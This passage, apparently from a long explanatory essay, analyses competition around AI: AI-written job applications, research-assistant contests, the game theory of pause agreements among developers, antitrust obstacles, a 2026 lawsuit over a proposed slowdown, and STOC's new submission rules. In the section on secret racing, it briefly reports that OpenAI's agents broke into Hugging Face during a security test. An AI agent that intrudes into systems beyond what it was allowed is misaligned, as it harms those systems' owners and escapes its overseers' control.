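### When every application is polished

Job applicants also compete for rank. A careful cover letter used to help employers choose among them, partly because it took time and understanding to write. When anyone can use AI to write a polished letter in seconds, it no longer sets an applicant apart.

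Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. They examined about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored how well each letter fitted the job, for instance whether the writer had read the advertisement and understood the task. Old letters pasted in almost unchanged got no credit for fit.

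Before ChatGPT, employers valued cover letters that fit the job. A letter that fit one standard deviation better raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in their bid, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to value fit, because workers who wrote better-fitting letters were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers' willingness to pay for a good letter fell sharply, and hired workers' letters no longer predicted who would finish. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the best-fitting ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time on them.

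| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications per job** | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| **Words per letter** | 89 | 111 |
| **Minutes per application** | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| **Success rate per application (before = 1)** | 1 | 0.45 |

Each application took about a quarter less time, but applicants together spent about 68 minutes on each job instead of 43, assuming the applications with a recorded time were typical. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, which makes it hard to tell good candidates from bad ones.

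AI letters can't be the whole reason for the crowding. Each freelancer sent only slightly more applications in the later period (an average of 12.8, up from 10.4). But the number of freelancers rose by 46%, while the number of jobs fell by 17%, partly because the later period was a few months shorter. ChatGPT may have attracted some of the newcomers by making it easier to apply or to write code.

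Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without informative letters to estimate the effect of losing this signal alone. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%. Freelancers were 4% worse off overall, even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers hardly gained, because they paid less but hired less able people.

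These results come from a model, and observed outcomes have been milder. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also finds that letters on Freelancer.com became less informative, but it finds no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages changed. Hiring could still have shifted from more able to less able freelancers, since that could leave both averages much the same. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about.

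Freelancer.com resembles the case in the rat-race example where AI makes everyone equally fast. Applicants no longer need to spend time writing letters, but able ones still want to stand out, and they may turn to something AI can't do as easily, such as a free trial project. They could then end up working harder for each job than when they wrote their own letters.

### More strong candidates for the same places

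A similar contest takes place in universities. Many people who want a doctorate in economics first spend a couple of years as a professor's research assistant, for low pay and the hope of a strong recommendation. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models how AI affects these pre-doctoral posts. The best doctoral programmes have a fixed number of places, so the more strong recommendations they receive, the less each one helps an applicant.

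Suppose 200 assistants with strong recommendations apply for 100 places, so each has a 50% chance. AI then helps assistants do more and better research, and 400 earn strong recommendations for the same 100 places, which cuts each one's chance to 25%. No assistant or professor can gain by giving up AI, because a candidate without a strong recommendation would do even worse. Wang concludes that assistants may end up worse off even though they are more productive.

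In Wang's model, AI also makes a recommendation harder to trust. A research assistant can use AI to produce a polished literature review without much thought, and the professor may not notice. Professors then have a reason to set tasks that show how an assistant thinks, which takes more of their own time.

The model contains no data on AI, but the competition it describes existed before AI. Wang cites research that found submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the acceptance rate fell from about 15% to 6% and papers became nearly three times as long. The model also counts only the effects on the candidates and their professors. If the extra research leads to useful discoveries, other people benefit even when no more candidates get in.

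### When workers hide their use of AI

Competition doesn't always push workers to use more AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would decide which 30% to invite back at double pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker had been and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

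Workers whose evaluators could see this switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% among the rest. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, although they could use the same help. They knew that the evaluator had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task. Telling them that the evaluator already knew of their good record made no difference.

The workers seem to have feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement, and they had some reason to. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked a person down slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

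The AI in this experiment only suggested labels, and people may feel differently about a chatbot. But the freelancers, like the Microsoft engineer who inflated a token count to avoid seeming to use too little AI, changed how they worked to impress their evaluators, to the detriment of the work. Whether competition leads people to use AI more or less depends on what they think their evaluators want to see.

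### When easier work makes worse jobs

AI may also reduce how hard people work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI makes adequate work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier. Employers may then stop paying for excellent work.

Suppose a good result is worth 100 to a firm. A careful worker always achieves it, while one who makes the minimum effort achieves it 70% of the time. To the worker, the effort of careful work is as bad as losing 20, and the minimum effort is as bad as losing 10. The firm can't observe effort, so it pays only for good results. Careful work raises the chance of payment by 30 percentage points, so the payment has to be at least 33.3 to make up for the extra effort of 10. If the firm pays that minimum, it keeps 66.7.

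AI now reduces the effort needed for minimal work to 4, but the effort needed for careful work only to 19. Because careful work takes 15 more effort, the firm would have to pay 50 for a good result, so it does better to settle for minimal work. If the worker could get a job elsewhere worth 10 after subtracting effort, the firm has to pay 14 on average and keeps 56. The worker's gain after subtracting effort falls from 13.3 to 10, and the firm is also worse off, even though AI has made the work easier.

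Fahn and colleagues find that workers who can use AI without permission will do so even when this is the result. After a worker accepts a job on given terms, using AI saves effort, and the worker has no reason to consider how the firm will later change those terms.

This model predicts lighter work for less pay, whereas Jiang and colleagues found longer hours and higher pay. Each could be right about different jobs. A lawyer whose extra hour becomes more valuable may work longer, while a support agent whose standard replies are now good enough may not be paid more for better ones. Fahn and colleagues also cite a survey in which people who used generative AI at work reported less mental effort. A person can put less thought into each task and still work a longer day, so the survey is consistent with the time diaries.

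## Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

In the two-firm example, each firm earns 1 when both rush and would earn 3 if both held back, so they have good reason to make a deal. But a public request to slow down did not work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that no developer could be confident the others would pause too.

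A proper agreement could give them that confidence. It would need to be legal and to have known parties, an agreed limit, a way to detect breaches and a penalty for them. The table compares a pact among a few developers with one among thousands of adopters.

| What a pact needs | A few developers | Thousands of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| **Known parties** | The leaders know one another, but newcomers and foreign developers may stay outside | Firms enter and leave every month |
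| **An agreed limit** | For example, a pause whenever a model fails a set test | "Slow adoption" means one thing in a bank and another in a warehouse |
| **Visible breaches** | Outside inspectors could work inside each company | A firm can automate a task without any rival noticing |
| **A penalty** | The others start racing again | Few firms would race again because of one small breach |
| **Legality** | Doubtful | Doubtful |

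Even a few developers would find it hard to settle the details of a pause. Anthropic has said that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In July 2026, the heads of three developers each wanted a different overseer, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States.

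A pact among companies that use AI would also be hard to keep, because the executives who signed it wouldn't control every use of AI in their companies. A product team with a deadline can automate a step without asking, and employees can use a chatbot on their own phones, so a chief executive might break the agreement without knowing it. If 1,000 companies with 20 teams each signed, somebody would have to monitor 20,000 teams.

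### When the same firms meet again

A voluntary agreement of this kind cannot enforce itself if firms choose only once, as in the layoff model, because rivals get no chance to respond. But most firms compete with the same rivals for years, and those rivals may later retaliate against a firm that breaks a promise.

Suppose the two firms face the same choice every quarter. Each holds back as long as the other does, but once it discovers a breach, it rushes in every later quarter. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. While both firms keep the agreement, each earns 3 a quarter. A firm that breaks it earns 5 in the first quarter and then 1 in every later quarter, because the agreement has collapsed.

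The choice depends on δ, the weight a firm gives to next quarter's profit compared with this quarter's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next quarter counts as much as 90 now. Earning 3 in every quarter is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). The firm keeps the agreement if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. By breaking the agreement, the firm gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later quarter, so it holds back if all the later quarters together matter at least as much to it as the present one.

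If a breach stays hidden for k quarters, the firm earns 5 in each of them before the collapse, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ 0.5

Deterring a breach that stays hidden for two quarters requires a quarterly discount factor (δ) of at least about 0.71, and deterring one that stays hidden for four requires about 0.84. In both cases, the firm must value profits at the time its rival finds out at least half as much as profits today.

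This condition is less demanding than it looks. A company that discounts future profits by 10% a year still values a dollar of profit seven years away at more than 50 cents today. So slow detection of violations would rarely be enough on its own to ruin an agreement between two firms that expect to compete on the same terms for decades.

Many AI companies don't expect that. If a start-up sees a 30% chance each quarter that it will fail, its δ is at most 0.7. It would keep the agreement if its rival would take one quarter to discover a breach, but not if it would take two, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

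Breaking the agreement may also give a firm a lasting lead. The 0.5 in the condition is the firm's gain from breaking the agreement (5 − 3) divided by the fall in its earnings when the agreement collapses (5 − 1). If its lead let it earn 2 after the collapse instead of 1, δ^k would have to be at least two thirds, which means a δ of about 0.90 when a breach stays hidden for four quarters. If it could earn 3, the same as under the agreement, it would lose nothing by breaking it and would do so however patient it was. A developer that believes the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead is in roughly this position.

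A mistake can also end an agreement. If there is a 5% chance each quarter that one firm wrongly believes the other has cheated, an agreement with a permanent penalty has only a 36% chance of lasting five years. The firms could return to restraint after a short punishment, but that would deter cheating less.

The more members an agreement has, the more likely it is that at least one will break it, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose each member independently has a 2% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year. With four members, there is a 92% chance that nobody does. With 100 members the chance is 13%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. A large agreement therefore has to tolerate some breaches, but then each member can expect the others to tolerate its own.

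Competing repeatedly gives a few AI developers a real chance of restraint, but it gives the thousands of companies that adopt AI very little chance. Even two patient firms may still rush, because if each expects the other to rush in every round, both will.

### When a disaster would ruin every developer

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a stronger reason for restraint. Two developers can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to the fastest possible progress, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

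The risk depends only on the more capable firm, so the leader can reduce it by pausing, while a follower who pauses gives up profit without making anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races to catch up. The leader either stays within the safety limit or goes a chosen distance beyond it, then waits for safety research or the rival to catch up.

In the main version of the game, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when the risk is high. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do, as in the coordination game. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

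Suppose two equally capable firms have just reached the safety limit. Their profits grow by 4% a year if both race, or by 2% if both advance only as fast as safety research, and they discount future profits by 10% a year. If both keep to the slower pace, each firm's future profits are worth 12.5 times its current annual profit. If both race, they are worth 16.7 times that profit with no risk of disaster, 12.5 times with a risk of 2% a year, and 9.1 times with a risk of 5%. Both firms therefore prefer the shared slower pace to a race if the risk is above 2% a year, although each might still gain by getting ahead alone.

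Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that keep their newest models to themselves for a while. They assume that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to generate profits and danger, only after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain, just as a longer k does in the two-firm example. Developers who want restraint therefore have a reason to let outsiders see their unreleased models.

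Part of this assumption doesn't fit recent events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so AI systems can be dangerous before their release. A developer that secretly races may therefore expose itself to the risk immediately, and this version of the model leaves out that reason for caution.

The results also depend on the assumption that a disaster would ruin both firms. A company whose chatbot gives customers bad advice doesn't bankrupt its whole industry, so most companies that adopt AI are closer to the low-risk case, in which firms race.

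### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, name five conditions that help developers cooperate: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperation, little to lose by cooperating when others don't, little to gain by not cooperating when others do, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

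Four of these correspond to numbers in the two-firm example. The table changes one number at a time and shows how much weight the firms must then give next quarter's profit to keep to the agreement, if a breach is discovered after one quarter.

| What changes | Example | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | – | 0.50 |
| **Larger shared gain** | Both hold back and earn 4 instead of 3 | 0.25 |
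| **Smaller advantage** | A lone rusher earns 4 instead of 5 | 0.33 |
| **Larger shared loss** | Both rush and earn 0 instead of 1 | 0.40 |
| **Less exposure** | A firm that holds back alone earns 0.5 instead of 0 | 0.50 |

Reducing a firm's exposure, meaning what it loses by holding back alone, doesn't change its temptation to cheat. But exposure and trust both matter when the firm is unsure what its rival will do. In the coordination game, where a firm that rushes alone earns only 2, a firm should hold back if it sees at least a 50% chance that its rival will too. If holding back alone earned it 0.5 instead of 0, a 33% chance would be enough.

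Askell and colleagues suggest several ways to improve these conditions, such as joint research on safety problems, more outside oversight and correcting false beliefs about the race. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge research finding that later entrants often do better. If developers overestimate the value of being first, better information could make the race less intense without any agreement.

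Companies that adopt AI may gain little from rushing ahead alone, because rivals can buy the same tools and soon catch up. But holding back alone is a large risk, because a company that does so can still lose customers. Trust is also hard to build among thousands of firms that barely know one another.

### Five conditions for a lasting race

A more pessimistic account comes from Ali Dasdan, a technology consultant. He calls a situation a "structural tragedy" if it meets five conditions:

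- Several independent parties take part.
- Each has two choices, one of which harms the others.
- The harmful choice is a dominant strategy.
- Everyone would prefer mutual restraint to the result.
- Agreements are hard to enforce.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026, version dated 26 November 2026) shows that the third and fourth conditions together are enough for a single round. If the parties are identical, both conditions are also necessary. The two-firm example meets both. The other conditions describe the setting, though difficult enforcement helps explain why a race lasts.

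Dasdan corrected the main theorem of earlier versions and added an exact condition for when a trigger strategy sustains cooperation. He describes lasting cooperation over working hours or AI as a hypothesis to examine, which his theorem doesn't settle. His framework therefore doesn't establish that every voluntary agreement must fail.

The fifth condition is the hardest to use because it can lead to circular reasoning. An observer may infer from a long race that enforcement is difficult, then cite difficult enforcement to explain the race. Avoiding this requires checking separately how quickly breaches are discovered and what happens to the firms that commit them. Dasdan cites Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that share resources such as fisheries as evidence that cooperation can succeed. It did so in small groups with clear boundaries, good monitoring and penalties that increased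 with repeated offences. A handful of developers could copy more of these features than an industry of adopters.

Dasdan applies the conditions to the question of why working hours remain long. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week within a century. American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. In Dasdan's model, each firm uses higher productivity to expand output, although firms and workers would all be better off if every firm shortened hours instead.

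The model assumes that the industry's total revenue is fixed. When firms produce more, they earn no more as a group, but customers get more goods for the same money. A "tragedy" for firms and workers is therefore not always one for society, since an agreement to limit output could help them while harming customers.

The paper also scores the severity of different tragedies, and advanced AI ranks above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. Dasdan calls this index heuristic. Proof-checking software has verified its arithmetic and his theorems, but that doesn't show that the scores chosen for each condition are right.

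### Why antitrust law is suspicious of a pact

Even a pact that firms could enforce might be illegal, partly because it could harm customers. In the two-firm output example, an agreement not to buy the cost-cutting tool would have left the firms 178 better off together and their customers 622 worse off. Competitors could sign the same agreement either to avoid a costly race or to exploit their customers.

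In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output, whatever their purpose. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, warns that a court could treat a pause in AI development this way because developers would be agreeing to stop making and releasing products.

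Courts may not accept safety as an antitrust defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought or sold it. But companies would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

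The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk. If each signs a contract with the same outside auditor, the arrangement is harder to defend. A direct agreement between the companies carries the most risk.

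If companies promise in writing to slow down, with inspections and penalties, each has a reason to trust the rest. But the same terms give a plaintiff proof that the companies agreed. A vague statement of shared intentions is safer in court, but it gives rivals little reason to slow down.

### The 2026 proposal and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued publicly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that more capable agents could do far more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face.

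Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was legally difficult and needed government support.

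He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman supported slower progress and wrote that OpenAI wanted federal safety rules, but did not need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Their positions may be closer than they sound, because a company can admit evaluators without agreeing anything with a rival, while a shared limit on the pace of development is what worries antitrust lawyers.

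Other rivals also backed Amodei. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok chatbot, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes how four paying subscribers used these responses as evidence in a lawsuit they filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers say the companies publicly proposed, accepted and confirmed an illegal agreement.

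The subscribers argue that people pay for a steady stream of better models, so they get less for their money if improvement slows and the price stays the same. They don't claim that prices rose. The complaint also describes a July statement in which staff of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, and it describes regular meetings since then. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

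The plaintiffs' case has an obvious difficulty, because the companies could publicly support an idea without promising to carry it out, and they may each have had their own reasons to favour a slower pace. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the alleged slowdown had not yet affected any product, but argue that the agreement had already changed each company's incentives to invest and to release products. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the lawsuit, but the model's poor test results are enough to explain that decision.

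As of the latest report on the lawsuit, from 3 October, the companies had not yet replied, and the court had not decided whether the four subscribers could represent others. The companies' replies were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court has scheduled its first case conference for 23 December. No ruling has yet clarified what developers may agree on.

The plaintiffs object to private agreements between companies. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, Huamani reports, and they don't object if companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a company that slows down alone faces the disadvantage that made it want an agreement.

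The White House encouraged a different kind of cooperation. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Companies apparently find it much easier to agree on how to check their models than on how fast to build them.

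In March 2026, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, reissue guidance on collaboration between competitors. The two agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents said they wanted to protect safety work that AI developers do together. Guidance could help companies distinguish a discussion of test methods from an agreement to delay a product. But private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers could still sue, and so could state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

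Felstead argues for a narrow mechanism rather than a general exemption for AI developers. Its conditions would prevent companies from using safety as a cover for collusion.

### Whether a pact would protect the leaders

Some critics suspect that the companies calling for restraint want to protect their own position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself.

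Safety requirements can also keep out newcomers. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares them to a drug approval process, designed by established companies, that makes generic drugs too expensive to sell. If inspections cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks called Amodei's regulatory proposals "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and warned of long queues for approval.

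The strength of this objection depends on the pact's terms. A limit that applies only to the most capable models restrains the leaders and gives followers time to catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Requiring an expensive inspection before any model is released would instead hold back the followers and help the leaders stay ahead. A pact that also covered prices or customers would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

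A company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the rule is necessary. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is sincere, so the companies that gain most from a pact shouldn't be the only ones to write it or decide whether anyone has broken it.

### The employers' version

Anna Tavis, who chairs the human capital management department at New York University's School of Professional Studies, thinks employers face the same problem as developers. She calls it "pretty much a prisoner's dilemma" in *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026). In her view, no employer wants to freeze its use of AI alone, which would be "basically surrender", and only the government can regulate them all at once.

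Employers probably can't solve the problem by agreeing to slow down. There are too many of them, they can't see one another's use of AI, and they don't face a common danger that could ruin them all. They are also subject to antitrust law. If competing insurers agreed to delay automated claims handling, policyholders could complain that the agreement had kept premiums high.

But "surrender" exaggerates what many firms would lose. Most American businesses were still not using AI in autumn 2026, according to the Census Bureau, and presumably they could still attract customers. A local builder can wait much longer to adopt AI than a software company whose clients compare it with faster rivals every month. Firms can also choose a pace between stopping and rushing, which a two-choice game leaves out.

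### What one firm can still do

Tavis recommends that each company decide who is responsible for vetting AI suppliers, reviewing contracts and asking suppliers about their controls. If a tool causes harm, she warns, "To say the vendor did it is not going to work." Following this advice is in a firm's own interest, because it can avoid some losses without its rivals' help.

The insurer that would rather launch with a 10% chance of a serious fault than pay for a delay could launch on time but let the system decide only a tenth of claims at first. Provided any serious fault shows up during this stage, the insurer's expected loss falls from 100,000 to 10,000, and the policyholders' from 400,000 to 40,000. The insurer would choose this on its own if the limited launch cost it less than 90,000. A small trial can miss rare faults, but it is much cheaper than a general delay.

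A company can also stop the races among its own staff without a rival's consent. It can abolish a usage ranking, protect time for testing or let reviewers block a launch. These changes may slow the company down somewhat, but they can also save money and prevent mistakes that would have caused delays later.

The most useful step for a developer may be to make its own conduct easier to check. If outside evaluators cut the time a breach would stay hidden from four quarters to one, the weight firms must place on future profit for the two-firm agreement to hold falls from 0.84 to 0.5. One company's evaluators reveal nothing about its rivals, but they let those rivals believe its promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

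Amodei also hopes that other companies will adopt responsible practices through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete for skilled researchers as well as customers.

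This strategy works only for practices that recruits or customers care about and can observe. A skilled researcher may refuse to join a developer that tests carelessly, but few policyholders will know how long their insurer tested its claims system. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that a company that stays ahead speeds up the whole field.

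## Rules that bind all competitors at once

A firm that slows down alone can lose business to rivals that don't. A rule that binds every firm removes that danger, because the rivals have to slow down too. It can also work among thousands of firms that don't know each other, since none has to trust another.

In the two-firm example, a firm gains 2 by rushing if its rival holds back (5 instead of 3) and 1 if its rival also rushes (1 instead of 0). Suppose a regulator fines firms that rush. If the fine times the chance of getting caught is more than 2, each firm does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both firms then earn 3 and neither pays a fine. If the regulator catches firms rushing half the time, the fine has to be above 4.

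A weakly enforced rule can be worse for an honest firm than no rule. With an expected fine of 1.5, a firm gains by rushing if its rival holds back (3.5 against 3) but loses by rushing if its rival also rushes (−0.5 against 0). One firm may then rush while the other holds back and earns 0, less than the 1 it would earn if both rushed with no rule. The coordination game needs less enforcement. A lone rusher earns only 2 in that game, so an expected fine just above 1 is enough to keep both firms from rushing.

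The rules that people have adopted or proposed for AI reach different competitors:

| Rule | Who sets it | Who must follow it | How breaches come to light | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on conference papers** | Conference committees | Researchers | Authors' names on the papers | Early trials |
| **Hiring on a few works** | Each university department | Applicants | The committee sees what applicants submit | Long use in Europe, but no measured effect |
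| **Industry labour contracts** | Unions and employers | Employers that sign | Workers' complaints | In force since 2023, effect on jobs unknown |
| **Automation tax** | Legislatures | Adopters | Payroll and purchasing records | Models only |
| **Layoff notices** | Legislatures | Larger employers | Mostly employers' own reports | Very little |
| **EU AI Act** | EU legislators | Developers and adopters | Checks by national regulators | Too early to tell |
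| **US frontier bills** | Congress | Developers | Audits and government tests | None is law |

### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is a small case that outsiders can largely observe. Researchers submit papers, a programme committee picks the best, and young researchers use their acceptances to compete for jobs. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem AI has created. People can now generate papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone studies them.

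The committee reports about 800 submissions for STOC 2025 and 2026. This almost certainly means 800 each year, because the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 after two similar conferences had grown by 50% and 66%. STOC's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 papers, about twice as many as before, even though the new rules already applied. The final number may be lower because the list predates the deadline for a compulsory video.

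When submissions to a conference rise, each author has a reason to submit more. Suppose a conference has room for 240 papers. A typical paper has a 30% chance of acceptance among 800 submissions and a 14% chance among 1,665, so an author who used to submit two papers now needs about four to expect the same success. Much of the extra work falls on reviewers, because AI has made papers easier to produce while refereeing them still takes a lot of effort. This imbalance prompted the series of essays that includes *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026). If three of STOC's 99 committee members read each paper, each member has to read about 50 papers instead of 24, although outside reviewers do some of this work.

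For STOC 2027, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, agree to public posting and disclose any substantive use of AI. For each paper, one author must also record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it. The committee voted for these rules and STOC's steering committee approved them, so they apply to every author. Under the call for papers, anyone who needs an exception must justify it to the chair.

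#### What the STOC rules can fix

The organisers can easily spot an author's sixth paper, because every submission carries its authors' names. But the cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. Suppose 950 authors would each submit one paper and 50 would each submit ten, all working alone. A cap of five cuts the total from 1,450 to 1,200. If AI then lets each of the 950 write two papers, the total rises to 2,150 without anyone breaking the rule. Some people do reach the limit, including one author whose name is on five consecutive entries in the public list.

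Higher caps have even less effect. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limited each author to 20 papers for 2027, but its submissions still tripled to 60,000, by STOC's count. That figure may include papers over the limit, which ICLR enforces by rejecting papers at random until every author complies. Random rejection discourages authors from exceeding the limit, since someone who submits 30 papers may lose the best ones. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a computer-vision conference, set the limit at 25.

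The required video adds work to every paper, including an author's first. Someone who generated a proof with an hour of prompting may need days to learn to explain it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, though, so an author who understands little of the proof could still have the paper accepted.

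The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks the video will check understanding and slow down people who generate papers from a few prompts. He writes in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that faking one with AI would be too expensive for now. That protection will weaken if video generation gets cheaper. He also worries that reviewers will mark down authors who aren't native speakers of English, and that the cap will hurt students with a very active adviser, because an adviser who works with ten students can be an author on only five of their papers.

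The duty to disclose AI use is much harder to enforce. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, notes that authors have no reason to lie if an honest answer can't count against them, but asks what reviewers should then do with the answer. If reviewers did hold it against authors, honest authors would suffer and others would learn to hide their AI use.

None of these rules creates more university jobs. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) describes hiring mainly at universities with sound finances, and cutbacks or freezes at many others. While good jobs are scarce, candidates who can't submit a sixth paper to STOC have a reason to send it to another conference. The committee calls its policies experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. To judge them, it would help to know how many papers arrived without a video and whether accepted authors could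 answer questions about their papers.

### Hiring on three recent works

A separate proposal addresses researchers' incentive to produce so many papers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count" and adds that computer scientists often count too. A group of theory faculty has asked hiring committees to consider any number of works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand the chosen works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

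Parts of Europe already do something close to this. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that Britain's national evaluation of universities and the main German and Dutch research funders consider only a few publications per person. Huiberts argues that applicants in such a system care only about their best three papers, because the rest don't count.

That probably overstates the effect, because someone who writes more papers has more to choose from. Suppose the quality of each paper is a random number between 0 and 1. The best three of n papers then have an average quality of (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.50 for someone with three papers, 0.82 with ten and 0.90 with 20. Going from three papers to ten therefore helps much more than going from ten to 20. If each extra paper takes time away from improving the others, the advantage of writing many shrinks further.

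Each department decides whether to follow the proposal, so it binds all applicants for one job but not all employers. If three departments out of ten adopt it, a long list of papers still helps a candidate at the other seven. Huiberts has applied for only one or two jobs that used the three-paper format. The cut-off date also favours people who wrote a lot before July 2026, since all their earlier work still counts.

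Mathematicians are considering similar changes. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard in October 2026 and concluded that academic incentives must change as AI alters the value of different kinds of work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that many of its recommendations may temporarily give faculty more work. Evaluating researchers by reading a few of their papers closely takes longer than counting their publications.

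### The Hollywood writers' contracts

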